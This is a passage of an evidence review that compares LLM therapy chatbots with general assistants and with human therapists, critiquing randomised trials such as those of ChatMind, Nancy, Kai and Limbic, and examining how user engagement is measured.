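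The most expensive method is to train the model itself on therapy conversations. Therabot's developers began training their own models for mental health in 2019, according to Spichak's news feature *How Does That Large Language Model Make You Feel?* (June 2026).

SDMH (2026), a professional society for digital mental health, says it is critical to distinguish general-purpose LLMs from purpose-built models. But a company can call its product purpose-built after adding only a page of instructions to a general-purpose LLM, so the label is little evidence of how much the product differs from ChatGPT.

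### ChatMind against ChatGPT

Kuta and colleagues compared ChatGPT with ChatMind, an app that offers solution-focused brief therapy by voice or text. In this therapy, people describe what they want to be different and look for a small step towards it. ChatMind first finds out what the problem is and what the person expects from the session, then guides them to such a step. Its developers used prompts and surrounding software rather than training their own model.

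The researchers enrolled 185 English-speaking adults, none of them in psychiatric treatment, and analysed the 147 who completed the first questionnaires properly. They asked 44 people to have three ChatMind sessions a week for three weeks, and 60 to have three ChatGPT conversations a week of at least ten minutes each. They told the ChatGPT group to talk as if to a therapy chatbot about whatever was bothering them. The other 43 only filled in questionnaires. Everyone got trial access to ChatMind afterwards, so the questionnaires-only group resembled a waitlist.

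The table gives between-group effect sizes with 95% confidence intervals. A positive number favours the chatbot named first.

| | ChatMind vs questionnaires only | ChatGPT vs questionnaires only | ChatMind vs ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 0.47 (0.11 to 0.84) | 0.44 (0.06 to 0.82) | 0.03 (−0.39 to 0.46) |
| Depression severity and impairment (ODSIS) | 0.25 (−0.15 to 0.66) | 0.12 (−0.26 to 0.50) | 0.13 (−0.25 to 0.51) |
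| Anxiety (GAD-7) | 0.37 (−0.08 to 0.83) | 0.27 (−0.16 to 0.70) | 0.11 (−0.32 to 0.54) |
| Well-being (WHO-5) | 0.12 (−0.26 to 0.51) | 0.20 (−0.17 to 0.56) | −0.07 (−0.44 to 0.29) |

Only the PHQ-9 showed a reliable benefit over questionnaires alone; the second depression questionnaire did not. PHQ-9 scores fell 2.7 points more with ChatMind and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT, both short of the 3.3 points that Kuta and colleagues cite as the smallest improvement that matters to patients. The ChatMind result also depends on the choice of test. The researchers' one-sided test, corrected for eight comparisons, gave p = 0.046, while a two-sided test with the same correction would give about 0.09.

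The two chatbots differed by 0.19 points on the PHQ-9. The confidence interval runs from 2.6 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.2 points in ChatGPT's, so a purpose-built chatbot could plausibly be better than a general one by as much as either chatbot was better than questionnaires, or worse by nearly as much. The researchers calculated that 16 people per group would be enough to detect a very large effect size of 1.24, and they planned for at least 26 to allow for dropout. With the numbers they recruited, they could reliably detect an effect size of about 0.6 between the chatbots, while detecting 0.2 would need several hundred people per group. Only 92 participants filled in the final questionnaire.

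In the ChatMind group, 39% completed all nine sessions, against 62% in the ChatGPT group. Kuta and colleagues suggest that the need for a promotional code put some people off ChatMind, and that its structured sessions may have been less engaging. The real gap could be smaller. The researchers could see how many ChatMind sessions each person started, but they relied on ChatGPT users to confirm each week that they had done their task, and some may have confirmed conversations they skipped.

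### Nancy, a chatbot built on a counselling model

Nancy is a Chinese chatbot built on PsyLLM, a model specialised for psychological counselling, so a trial of it tests deeper specialisation than ChatMind's prompts. In the preprint *Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026) randomised 501 Mandarin-speaking adults with at least mild symptoms to 28 days of Nancy, ChatGPT, an e-book about mental health or a waitlist.

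| Nancy's advantage over | PHQ-9 points | GAD-7 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 2.13 (0.59 to 3.66) | 1.58 (0.08 to 3.08) |
| Waitlist | 2.95 (1.54 to 4.35) | 1.90 (0.56 to 3.24) |
| E-book | 5.81 (4.38 to 7.23) | 3.35 (2.00 to 4.70) |

The purpose-built chatbot's advantage over ChatGPT corresponds to effect sizes of 0.44 for depression and 0.35 for anxiety. This is the best evidence so far that a specialised chatbot relieves symptoms more than a general assistant does. It is consistent with the ChatMind trial, whose wide interval includes a two-point advantage.

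The e-book result is a reason for caution. Nancy beat the waitlist by 2.95 points and the e-book by 5.81, which implies that the e-book group ended about 2.9 points more depressed than people who received nothing. Judging by the width of the confidence intervals, that gap is about four standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. An e-book of facts about mental health is unlikely to make people that much more depressed. People who had hoped for a chatbot may have been disappointed and rated themselves worse, or the dropouts may have differed between groups in ways that the researchers' estimates of missing scores did not capture.

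Whatever raised the e-book group's scores could also have affected the ChatGPT group. People who join a trial of a new counselling chatbot could be disappointed too if they are told to use ChatGPT, which they may already have. By the same subtraction, ChatGPT users ended only 0.8 PHQ-9 points better off than the waitlist, much less than the 2.5 points in Kuta and colleagues' trial.

Other results in the trial suggest a smaller difference between Nancy and ChatGPT. Users rated the two as equally empathic, and positive and negative mood did not differ reliably between any of the groups. A real two-point fall in depression scores would normally come with some change in mood. Nancy's users wrote slightly more, with a median of 17.2 turns per day of use compared with 16.4 for ChatGPT, but this difference is too small to explain much.

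### One mindfulness course in three formats

In the pilot study *GenAI-DBT*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 45 university students the same 30-day course in the mindfulness skills of dialectical behaviour therapy. One group used web pages with text, videos and a mood tracker. A second group had the same pages and a general LLM chatbot. The third had the pages and a purpose-built version of the chatbot, with therapy-specific prompts and retrieval from a store of therapy material. This version created practice scenarios from the student's own situation and gave feedback on how the student had applied the skill.

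The researchers asked students to do at least four ten-minute sessions a week. Students with the purpose-built chatbot met that target in 71% of weeks, compared with 53% for those with web pages alone and 42% for those with the general chatbot. The general chatbot does not seem to have helped students keep practising, but structure may have helped a good deal.

But these percentages come from groups of 14, 15 and 13 people. Over the month, the purpose-built chatbot group practised 14.7 times on average, the web group 12.6 times and the general chatbot group 11.7 times. The two chatbot groups differed by three sessions, or about one and a half standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. Ye and colleagues rightly present the engagement figures as descriptive.

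The purpose-built version also awarded achievements and experience points, which the other two lacked. Two students said in interviews that these rewards motivated them to continue. Game-like rewards have nothing to do with therapy or language models, and they would probably have helped the web group as well.

Mindfulness and difficulties with emotion regulation changed by similar amounts in all three groups. With so few students, the researchers could have reliably detected only a difference of about one standard deviation or more between the chatbots. The students averaged about 11 on the PHQ-9, a moderate depression score, but the researchers used that questionnaire only to decide who could take part.

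One measure favoured the purpose-built chatbot. Software scored the students' first and last messages in each session from 0 (negative) to 10 (positive), and the score rose by 4.3 with the purpose-built chatbot and 1.6 with the general one. Ye and colleagues caution that the score reflects the students' words, not their feelings. A session that starts with a difficult situation and ends with feedback on a completed exercise invites a cheerful last message, whereas a question-and-answer session has no set ending. The students' own mood ratings before and after practice did not differ reliably between the groups.

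### What blinded ratings of a session can show

Limbic's study in *Nature Medicine* found a large advantage for specialisation, but on a different kind of outcome. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026) randomised 227 people to a live text session with an LLM alone (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3), one of the same LLMs with Limbic's cognitive layer, or a licensed CBT therapist. Six therapists took part, according to Emora Health's *AI outperformed therapists*.

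Twenty-two clinicians scored the transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted each session. They used the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which measures how competently a therapist delivers CBT. Sessions with the layer scored 43% higher than sessions with the LLMs alone, and the clinicians preferred them 83% of the time. The gain was similar for all four LLMs.

Sessions with the layer also scored higher than the human sessions. Limbic reports that 74% of the sessions with the layer outscored the top tenth of human sessions. However, participants' ratings of the AI and the therapists were statistically indistinguishable.

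The clinicians rated the therapist's side of the conversation, including whether it had a clear structure, showed empathy and asked questions that led the person to examine a thought. These ratings don't show how the person felt afterwards. Someone can complete an exemplary thought record and still lie awake worrying, or feel better after a rambling chat. Good technique may lead to better results on average, but a trial has to measure symptoms to show it. McFadyen and colleagues did measure symptoms for an app that includes the layer, and it relieved them no more than a workbook did.

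The text format also suited the LLMs, which can produce a well-organised paragraph in seconds, while a therapist has to type and can't hear hesitation or see a face. Because each therapist's sessions tend to be similar, the human average depends heavily on which six therapists Limbic hired. Comparing the LLMs with and without the layer avoids both problems and gives a more convincing result, although Limbic sells the layer and ran the study.

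Limbic also offers some evidence on recovery, from 8,920 people who used its app in everyday life, including patients of NHS Talking Therapies. Over about ten weeks, 52% of those with the most exposure to the layer recovered, against 33% of those with less. But the layer is most active during structured therapeutic sessions and least active during open chat, so the high-exposure group is largely people who chose to do structured work. They may have been more motivated from the start, as may the app users who took guided sessions in McFadyen and colleagues' trial. The NHS patients were also seeing a human therapist, which makes it even harder to say what caused the recovery.

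An observational study of 65 students with mild to moderate problems rated an LLM's competence over full CBT sessions. The model managed the basics but struggled to adapt to the individual, according to PsyPost's *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*. This is a plausible account of where an LLM needs help, but competence ratings, like Limbic's, don't show whether users' symptoms improved.

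### What a general assistant does for well-being

The largest randomised trial of a general assistant for personal problems comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests. The researchers combined ten questionnaires, including short ones for depression and anxiety, into one well-being score.

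Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, but the group felt no better than the controls, who had chatted about hobbies. Right after the conversation, the group's well-being was slightly lower than the controls' (by 0.09 on the combined score), perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about a problem. By the follow-up the difference was 0.02, with an interval from 0.07 below the control group to 0.04 above it. The sample was large enough to rule out all but a very small lasting benefit.

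Luettgau and colleagues' trial is relevant to purpose-built chatbots because it also varied the instructions given to GPT-4o for a single conversation. About half of the people discussing a problem got a version with a safety-oriented prompt that drew on CBT and goal-setting, but this made no difference to their well-being. Giving the model the person's questionnaire answers and background helped slightly. People who got this version had better well-being at follow-up than those who got general advice, but no better than the hobby group.

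The trial's participants came from the general population, and many had no symptoms to relieve. They had one conversation, while the ChatMind and Nancy trials ran for weeks. The control group also talked to GPT-4o, so the trial could not show whether the assistant was better than nothing. Two of the researchers have worked for Limbic, which competes with general assistants, but the large sample and demanding control group outweigh that concern.

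People's preferences also affect how much they value a chatbot's support. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather tell a human or an AI about a recent emotional experience, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute chat with one or the other. Only those who had preferred the AI rated its support as better than a human's. If the same holds for choices between chatbots, a trial that assigns people to a therapy app or to ChatGPT without letting them choose may understate how much each helps those who would seek it out.

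Shi and colleagues then worked with OpenAI on a 28-day study in which 981 people had short daily conversations with an AI. People became more inclined to take personal matters to an AI and less inclined to take them to a human, but only when the conversations turned personal. The study doesn't show whether symptoms improved. It suggests that someone who starts confiding in ChatGPT while asking about something else may well continue, which makes it harder for a purpose-built product to reach them.

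### The argument over specialised products

Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the work on Therabot, makes the strongest claims for specialised products. He told Spichak that general-purpose LLMs can often cause direct harm, for example to people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Someone who fears having left the stove on may repeatedly ask for reassurance, and a chatbot that gives it each time can strengthen the compulsion. A therapist would encourage the person to tolerate the doubt, and a developer can train a chatbot to do the same.

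Jacobson says his team's internal data show that Therabot is superior to other models, but the team will not test it against them because it considers their use unsafe. This objection has some merit for people as ill as those in the Therabot trial. It is weaker for people with mild symptoms, and weaker still for those who already confide in ChatGPT every week and could do so under supervision in a trial. Two teams have randomised people to ChatGPT. Outsiders cannot check Jacobson's claim that Therabot is superior until his team publishes a comparison.

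The psychiatrist John Torous thinks the burden of proof is on the makers of specialised products. He told Spichak that as general models quickly become more capable and safer, these companies will have to test their products against them "to do a better job of justifying themselves". The psychologist Shannon Wiltsey Stirman points out that the trial of ChatMind did not use a specially designed foundation model, so it could not show what training a model for therapy adds. Nancy's trial comes closer to showing this.

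Torous has also questioned whether the distinction is useful for safety at all, in a 2026 *JAMA* article with Nelson and Kalinich titled *Specialized or General-Purpose—The Wrong Question for Mental Health AI Safety*. There are good reasons for this view. The label records what the developer intended, but a user's safety depends on how the product responds when they mention suicide, perhaps after weeks of harmless conversation. Wiltsey Stirman says that guardrails weaken over long use, which can happen to either kind of product. A health service would learn more from testing the specific product than from asking which category it belongs to.

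It still matters whether therapy chatbots are more effective than general assistants, because a service that pays for a therapy chatbot should know what it gets beyond a free assistant. This is hard to establish because the free assistants keep changing. Kuta and colleagues' participants used GPT-4o, or the smaller GPT-4o-mini once they reached the free message limit, between November 2024 and early 2025, and the results appeared in April 2026. Luettgau and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, and Limbic's comparison included GPT-4 and Llama 3. All of these models are several generations behind the assistants people use now.

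Shi and colleagues dealt with this by running their five-minute experiment twice, first with GPT-4o and then with Claude Opus 4.6. This is practical for a short conversation, but repeating a month-long trial with hundreds of people would be expensive.

Newer models could narrow the gap if they ask good questions without special instructions. The gap could also stay the same for products that add prompts and classifiers to someone else's LLM, because they can switch to the newer model, and Limbic's layer raised the ratings of all four LLMs by similar amounts. Developers of products with their own trained model, such as Nancy, must repeat the training to keep up, so Nancy's two-point lead over ChatGPT may shrink with the next release of either.

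## How does chatbot support compare with help from a human?

Few trials have compared an LLM chatbot with a human helper. In the largest, a team at Reichman University in Israel randomly assigned 995 distressed students to 12 weeks with a chatbot called Kai, 12 weeks of face-to-face group therapy, or a waitlist. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, April 2026) reported that Kai reduced anxiety more than group therapy did. A second paper on the trial, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), gave fuller results for 977 students.

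### What the students received

The students were not in therapy or on psychiatric medication, and they received course credit for taking part. Their symptoms were mostly mild, with average scores of 7.4 on the GAD-7 and 7.9 on the PHQ-9.

Kai works inside WhatsApp or iMessage. It asks new users about their mood and difficulties, then draws up a plan, mainly of structured programmes for stress, anxiety and low mood. It sends a supportive prompt in the morning and guides the user through a review of the day in the evening. Users also get breathing exercises, short meditations, gratitude tasks and a weekly summary. They can write to Kai about anything at any time, and it replies, drawing on earlier conversations. "Conversation is only one layer," Shoshani told Dolan (2026), in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*. The figures on use count all messages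 together, so it is not known how much time the students spent on exercises and how much on open conversation.

Kai also has human staff. Software scans messages for signs of acute distress, and licensed clinicians review the flagged ones in real time and can contact the user. Reichman University's *Therapy at your fingertips* describes a 24-hour support team. Because the trial tested Kai with this staff in place, its results may not carry over to an LLM on its own.

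The group therapy used many of the same techniques. A licensed clinical psychologist led each group of about 20 students through 12 weekly 90-minute sessions. Sessions combined open sharing with cognitive restructuring, relaxation, mindfulness, gratitude journals and assertiveness practice. The psychologists delivered more than 90% of the planned content, according to checklists they filled in and discussed in supervision.

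### Kai's users improved a little while the others got worse

The table gives average scores from the second paper. Higher is worse on the first two questionnaires and better on the last two.

| | Kai | Group therapy | Waitlist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anxiety (GAD-7) at start | 7.22 | 7.47 | 7.50 |
| Anxiety at 12 weeks | 6.31 | 8.65 | 8.66 |
| Depression (PHQ-9) at start | 7.64 | 8.15 | 7.91 |
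| Depression at 12 weeks | 6.72 | 7.88 | 8.90 |
| Well-being (WHO-5, 0 to 100) at start | 54.9 | 52.4 | 53.0 |
| Well-being at 12 weeks | 61.4 | 53.1 | 50.4 |
| Life satisfaction at start | 27.95 | 27.81 | 27.78 |
| Life satisfaction at 12 weeks | 28.98 | 27.83 | 26.31 |

In the analysis of all 995 students, Kai's advantage on the GAD-7 anxiety scale was 2.17 points over group therapy (confidence interval 1.67 to 2.67) and 2.15 over the waitlist (1.65 to 2.65), each about 0.45 baseline standard deviations. On the PHQ-9 depression scale, Kai beat the waitlist by 1.99 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations, but its 0.65-point lead over group therapy was not significant after correction for the number of outcomes. On well-being, Kai led group therapy by 5.7 points and the waitlist by 9.2. On life satisfaction, the second paper reports a lead of 1.0 point over group therapy and 2.5 over the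 waitlist, or about 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations.

More than half of Kai's advantage on anxiety came from the other students getting worse. Kai users' GAD-7 scores fell by 0.9 points, while scores in the other two groups rose by about 1.2. Shoshani told Dolan that the trial took place during a prolonged period of national stress, which would explain a general rise. If so, Kai mostly kept students from becoming more anxious, and its advantage might be smaller in a less stressful place or year.

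The difference between the groups looks larger in the share of students who recovered. HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* reports that, of students who started with a GAD-7 score of 10 or more, 57.9% of Kai users dropped below 10 in 12 weeks, compared with 14.4% in group therapy and 9.8% on the waitlist. The waitlist figure is surprisingly low, because regression to the mean alone should bring many people back under a cut-off, as it did for post-traumatic stress in the same trial. There, 54% of the waitlisted students who began above the threshold ended below it. Post-traumatic stress was also the only outcome on which the three groups did not differ.

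Three months after the programmes ended, Kai users still scored 1.6 points lower on the GAD-7 anxiety scale than the therapy group and 2.0 points lower than the waitlist. By then, about 35% of the students in each group had stopped answering. Kai users also remained less depressed than the waitlist, but their advantage over the therapy group was still too small to be reliable.

### Was the group therapy a fair opponent?

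Group therapy did not reduce anxiety more than the waitlist did, so Kai's lead over group therapy on anxiety is the same result as its lead over the waitlist. It shows only that Kai did better than a therapy that was not working for anxiety. Group therapy did beat the waitlist by 1.25 points on depression, and it also improved well-being.

Group size may be part of the reason. In a 90-minute session with 20 students, each has at most four and a half minutes to speak on average. Some students also complained about the commute and the fixed weekly time. Attendance was still good, as students came to an average of 10.3 of the 12 sessions and 72% came to at least ten. Kai users wrote on about three days a week, and 61% were still active in the last week.

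The researchers estimate that Kai users spent 82 minutes a week on the app, or about 16 hours over the trial, close to the 15 and a half hours that the average therapy participant attended. The 82 minutes, which were not logged directly, equal the average number of words written per week (1,643) divided by 20, so the researchers apparently assumed a writing speed. Even if the hours were equal, Kai users had the chatbot to themselves the whole time and could use it at the moment of distress.

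Shoshani and colleagues acknowledge that the two treatments differed in availability and personalisation as well as content. Shoshani told HCPLive that she would not describe AI as "better than therapy" and that a weekly group may not have been enough for some students under prolonged stress.

There are other reasons for caution about the trial. Shoshani is chief psychologist at Kai.ai, although an assistant without ties to the company handled the randomisation and the analysts did not know who was in which group. As in most of these trials, students rated their own symptoms and knew what they had received. The second paper lists 12-week scores for all 977 students, which is surprising because the trial had lost more than a third of them three months later. Either every student answered while they were earning credit, or the figures leave out or estimate missing answers.

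The researchers registered the trial publicly about a month after data collection began. The registry entry, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), lists substance use as a sixth main outcome, but neither paper reports it among its main results. The entry also describes a second experiment that would compare Kai with weekly individual sessions at the university's counselling service, which would be a much better test of whether Kai can match a therapist.

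According to Dolan, Kai users also became less likely to say that they intended to seek traditional therapy, as the researchers had predicted. This is a good result if those students no longer needed therapy, but not if the chatbot only made waiting more comfortable. Questionnaires about intentions can't show which happened.

### Feedback from an LLM or a therapist

In the Swedish trial of web-based CBT for social anxiety, therapists did only one part of their usual job, writing comments on participants' homework. The LLM could do the same task in the same format, which made a close comparison possible. According to ISRCTN's *Can artificial intelligence provide effective feedback in online therapy for social anxiety?* (2026), participants received one or two messages a week of about 200 to 350 words each. Of the 13 therapists, ten were psychology students in their last term of clinical training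 and three were licensed psychologists. The LLM's messages came from OpenAI models, with GPT-5.1 used after the first weeks.

Hlynsson and colleagues also tested whether it matters who people think is writing. They told half of each feedback group the truth about who was writing and told the other half the opposite. The consent form had warned everyone that some information might be false.

Before randomisation, 349 applicants rated how credible the treatment seemed and how much they expected it to help, once imagining feedback from a therapist and once imagining it from an AI. About 74% rated the therapist higher, 14% rated the AI higher, and the rest rated them equally. The average gap was 0.72 standard deviations in the therapist's favour, so telling participants which one they were getting would have put the AI at a clear disadvantage from the start of the trial.

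At the end of treatment, people who got feedback from an LLM scored 1.15 points worse on the 68-point social anxiety questionnaire than people who got feedback from a therapist, with a confidence interval from 3.62 points better to 5.91 points worse. The effect size was 0.10 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.33 to 0.53. The abstract confusingly gives the interval in points next to this effect size.

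The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 0.30 standard deviations, or 3.32 points. The interval extends well past that margin, so the trial did not show that LLM feedback is non-inferior. It did not show that LLM feedback is worse, either. A Bayesian analysis estimated a 79% probability that the true difference is within the margin in either direction, a 17% probability that the LLM is worse by more than the margin, and a 4% probability that it is better by more than the margin. Because the trial stopped early, it had only a 50% to 60% chance of demonstrating non-inferiority.

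The size of the gap also depends on who is counted. Among the 96 people who supplied final scores, the LLM group did 3.12 points worse after adjustment for starting scores, nearly three times the main estimate. The main analysis also includes the weekly scores of people who later dropped out. This method is usually safer, but it relies on those weekly scores being a good guide to what their final scores would have been.

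Even a clear pass would have been limited evidence for the LLM. The researchers planned the trial expecting participants with feedback to do better than those without it by 0.46 standard deviations. With a margin of 0.30, the LLM could lose about two thirds of that benefit and still count as good enough. People with feedback also did no better than people working alone, so an LLM could have matched the therapists without either adding any benefit. Hlynsson and colleagues acknowledge this second problem. The trial's public registration dates from April 2026, when recruitment was almost over, so nobody outside the team could check beforehand which margin it would use.

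Telling participants that the writer was a human or an AI made no detectable difference to their symptoms or to how they rated their relationship with the writer. In principle this is important, because in an earlier study of social anxiety, patients who were told that their real drug was a placebo responded less than a third as often as those told the truth. But the deception only partly worked. Asked afterwards to rate the source from 0 (certainly an AI) to 100 (certainly a human), people told it was a human gave an average of 46.5, and people told it was an AI gave 26.5. Since even the first group leaned slightly towards AI, we can learn little from the trial about patients who are sure that a therapist is reading their homework.

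Per Carlbring, who led the trial and has received honoraria from OpenAI, says in Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026), "We have not shown that AI can replace psychologists." The team plans a larger study to test whether the two kinds of feedback are equivalent.

### Scoring a chatbot's sessions like a therapist's

A trial that measures symptoms can show whether people feel better, but not what the chatbot did well or badly. The observational study of 65 students mentioned earlier, led by Arthur Bran Herbener at Aarhus University in Denmark, looked at the second question. According to PsyPost, each student had one 30-minute session with an LLM about a problem such as presentation anxiety, worry or perfectionism, and the sessions averaged 49 messages. A second model tracked the time and the conversation, and prompted the first to move from building rapport to understanding the problem,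 then to an exercise, and then to closing the session.

Trained graduate students rated the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which runs to 66 points. By convention, 40 is the minimum for competent CBT. The LLM averaged 38.1 and reached 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. Human therapists averaged 40.3 across 18 earlier studies that the researchers pooled. When the researchers counted only the six best human studies, the difference between the LLM and the therapists was no longer statistically significant.

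The LLM scored higher than human therapists on general skills such as warmth, validation and working collaboratively, but lower on skills specific to CBT. It had trouble identifying the belief behind a student's distress, asking questions that let students reach their own conclusions, and fitting the technique to the person. Such a chatbot would probably respond warmly to the worried presenter from the first section and offer a sensible exercise, but it might miss that the dread comes less from the slides than from a belief that one mistake proves incompetence. The result fits the finding of Sinha and colleagues that models validate feelings more readily than they test thoughts. It also suggests that software that moves a session through its phases on time doesn't ensure that the chatbot does the right thing in each phase.

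The comparison with humans is rough. The human scores came from other studies with different patients, and raters in those studies could usually hear the session, while raters here read text and knew that an AI had written half of it. Limbic's blinded comparison of LLM and human sessions produced a result more favourable to the LLM, but under conditions that gave it an advantage. The variation between the 65 sessions may matter more to a service than their average, because an individual patient's sessions may be better or worse than the average.

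### Using a chatbot alongside people

A service can offer both chatbot and human support. In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, Tulbure, Spătaru and colleagues gave Romanian students with mild to moderate symptoms four weekly group sessions and a chatbot to use between them. The sessions taught CBT skills, including cognitive restructuring and acting opposite to anxious urges. The chatbot ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with instructions based on the same programme, and students could press a button to share a conversation with the therapist.

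Nineteen students started and 17 finished. Their anxiety scores on the GAD-7 fell from 10.2 to 7.2 and their well-being improved, but the changes in depression and social anxiety were not significant. There was no control group, so it is impossible to tell how much of the fall in anxiety was due to the group, the chatbot or the passage of time.

The figures on use are more informative. The students were active on a median of 23 out of 34 days, which the researchers call substantial engagement, but the median student sent only 15 messages and had three conversations, so most of those active days can't have involved any chatting. One student shared 26 of the roughly 31 conversations that therapists received through the sharing button, which linked the two halves of the programme.

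In a focus group, students valued the chatbot late at night, and some found it easier to confide in than a room of strangers. Others found it impersonal and repetitive, with frequent advice to "Breathe!" They preferred the group meetings because talking to others with the same problem helped more. A chatbot may still be useful between sessions, but testing this would require a trial that randomises people to the group with or without it.

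The one randomised trial of this kind in a British health service was too small to tell us much. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* reports a trial of Wysa, a hybrid chatbot, among patients waiting for NHS Talking Therapies in London. Researchers invited 625 people, but only 99 agreed to take part. They randomised 76 and lost track of 30. Over 12 weeks, depression scores improved by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it.

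The Swedish trial suggests another way to combine LLM and human support, with the LLM drafting feedback for patients and a psychologist approving it. Therapists in this kind of treatment spend about 20 minutes a week on each patient's feedback, so the time saved depends on how carefully they read the drafts. The psychologist in the trial changed none of the messages, perhaps because they were all good, or perhaps because finding no mistakes led the psychologist to check less carefully.

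### What "as good as a therapist" would require

To show that a chatbot matches a therapist, a trial needs a therapist who demonstrably helps. In Kai's trial, group therapy did not outperform the waitlist on anxiety, and in the Swedish trial, participants who received feedback did not do better than those who received none. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* compared AI-delivered CBT with CBT from peer counsellors in young adults, and neither was reliably better than no intervention in the main analysis. A fair test therefore also needs an untreated group, and preferably individual therapy from experienced therapists.

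Whether a trial should give the chatbot and human groups the same amount of support depends on the question. A health service choosing between the two should compare them as it would offer them, so the chatbot's round-the-clock access counts as an advantage. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot conducts therapy as well as a person has to give both groups the same exercises and the same number and length of sessions.

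A fair comparison between chatbots and therapists also has to include the kinds of patients therapists treat. Shoshani and colleagues excluded students who were acutely suicidal or severely ill, Hlynsson and colleagues excluded people with severe depression or a significant suicide risk, and Herbener's team excluded anyone with a diagnosed disorder. When symptoms are mild, the results of a therapist and a chatbot have little room to differ.

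The margin should be small compared with what therapy achieves. In Cuijpers and colleagues' analysis, therapy for depression beat usual care by 0.63 standard deviations, so a margin of 0.30 would allow a chatbot to lose almost half of that. Smaller margins need much larger trials. If the two treatments are truly equal, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority is roughly

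n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ margin²

with the margin in standard deviations. That gives 174 people per group for a margin of 0.30 and 392 for a margin of 0.20, all of whom must supply final scores. If the chatbot is in truth slightly worse, by 0.1, even the wider margin needs 392. The Swedish trial had 48 final scores on each side.

*Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* cites an older four-week trial in which the scripted chatbot Woebot was reportedly non-inferior to a clinician-led CBT group for depression. The paper notes that the trial reported neither an effect size nor a significance test.

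Finally, someone other than the patient should judge the outcome. Every comparison here relies on patients' own ratings or on transcripts. Having a clinician interview patients without knowing which treatment they had would remove only part of the bias, because the clinician would still depend on what patients say.

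## Does more use bring more benefit?

Kai's users spent an estimated 16 hours with their chatbot over 12 weeks and ended up less anxious than students on a waitlist. Users of the Limbic app spent about an hour over six weeks and improved no more than people with a workbook. The Limbic users may have done too little, but the trials also differed in the people they recruited and the help they gave the control group, so comparing them can't show whether more use brings more benefit. This matters because services can pay for reminders and features that keep people using a tool, but many hours with a chatbot may also harm users.

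### Five ways to count use

Researchers use the term "engagement" for how much and in what way people use a tool, and they measure it in at least five ways. None of these measures works equally well for a chatbot and a workbook.

| Measure | With a chatbot | With a workbook |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Openings | The app logs every one | The website logs visits but misses printed copies |
| Minutes | Include time when the user has put the phone down | The same, and miss time spent on paper |
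| Messages | Include small talk as well as exercises | No equivalent |
| Modules completed | Software can record that an exercise reached its end | A reader can view every page and write nothing |
| Dropout | People may stop using the chatbot, or stop answering questionnaires | The same |

Minutes of use depend on how researchers treat idle time. McFadyen and colleagues discarded workbook sessions of 148 minutes or more and app sessions of 93 minutes or more, because people had probably left the material open. A workbook left open for two hours over dinner would still have counted as two hours of use. Minutes are also hard to compare because the same exercise can take longer in conversation. If a thought record takes five minutes on paper and 15 in a chat, the chatbot user records three times the minutes for the same exercise.

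A low dropout rate can also be misleading, because people may fill in a trial's questionnaires for the payment even if they have almost stopped using the treatment. In the Limbic trial, the researchers paid participants to fill in the final questionnaire, and 83% of both groups did. By then the workbook group was spending an average of half a minute a week on the workbook.

Gong and colleagues averaged the engagement figures from 29 trials of CBT chatbots because the measures were too inconsistent to pool. On average, users were active on about 13 days in four weeks, sent 494 messages and completed 7.6 modules. The share who finished the programme ranged from 2.8% to 94%. An average of 22% of participants dropped out, and 27 of the 29 trials lost fewer than half. The reviewers call this adequate engagement, but half is a generous limit for dropout, which mostly shows whether people stayed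 in the trials rather than how much they used the chatbots.

Users were fairly satisfied. Five trials reported an average satisfaction score of 3.7 out of 5, and in four others 71% to 88% of participants were inclined to recommend the chatbot. People who gave up early are less likely to have answered these questions. Users commonly complained that the content was repetitive, the conversation was impersonal and the chatbot misunderstood them. The reviewers link exceptionally high dropout to inaccurate or irrelevant answers. Most of these chatbots were scripted or narrowly trained, and an LLM should misunderstand people less often, as the generative version of Woebot did.

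### Why heavy users can improve more with a useless tool

Gong and colleagues write that higher use generally goes with better outcomes. That pattern can arise even when a chatbot has no effect. For example, 50 of 100 users might improve by four points on the GAD-7 for other reasons, credit the chatbot and complete 20 sessions. The other 50 might not improve, conclude that it is useless and stop after five. Completing 20 sessions would then be associated with a four-point improvement, and completing five with none.

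Motivation has a similar effect, because someone determined to get better may use the app more and also sleep more regularly, see friends and go to therapy. This may have happened among the NHS patients whose records Limbic used to plan its trial. Patients who logged in to the app also missed a smaller share of their therapy appointments than those who never logged in, a difference of 6 percentage points. The app may have encouraged people to attend, or reliable people may be the ones who both use the app and go to their appointments.

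The bias can also make a chatbot look less helpful than it is. If people write to it mainly on bad days, heavy users will look worse off even if each conversation helps, as may have happened with Rosie. Adjusting for initial symptoms removes only part of the bias, since it does not account for motivation or what happens during the following weeks.

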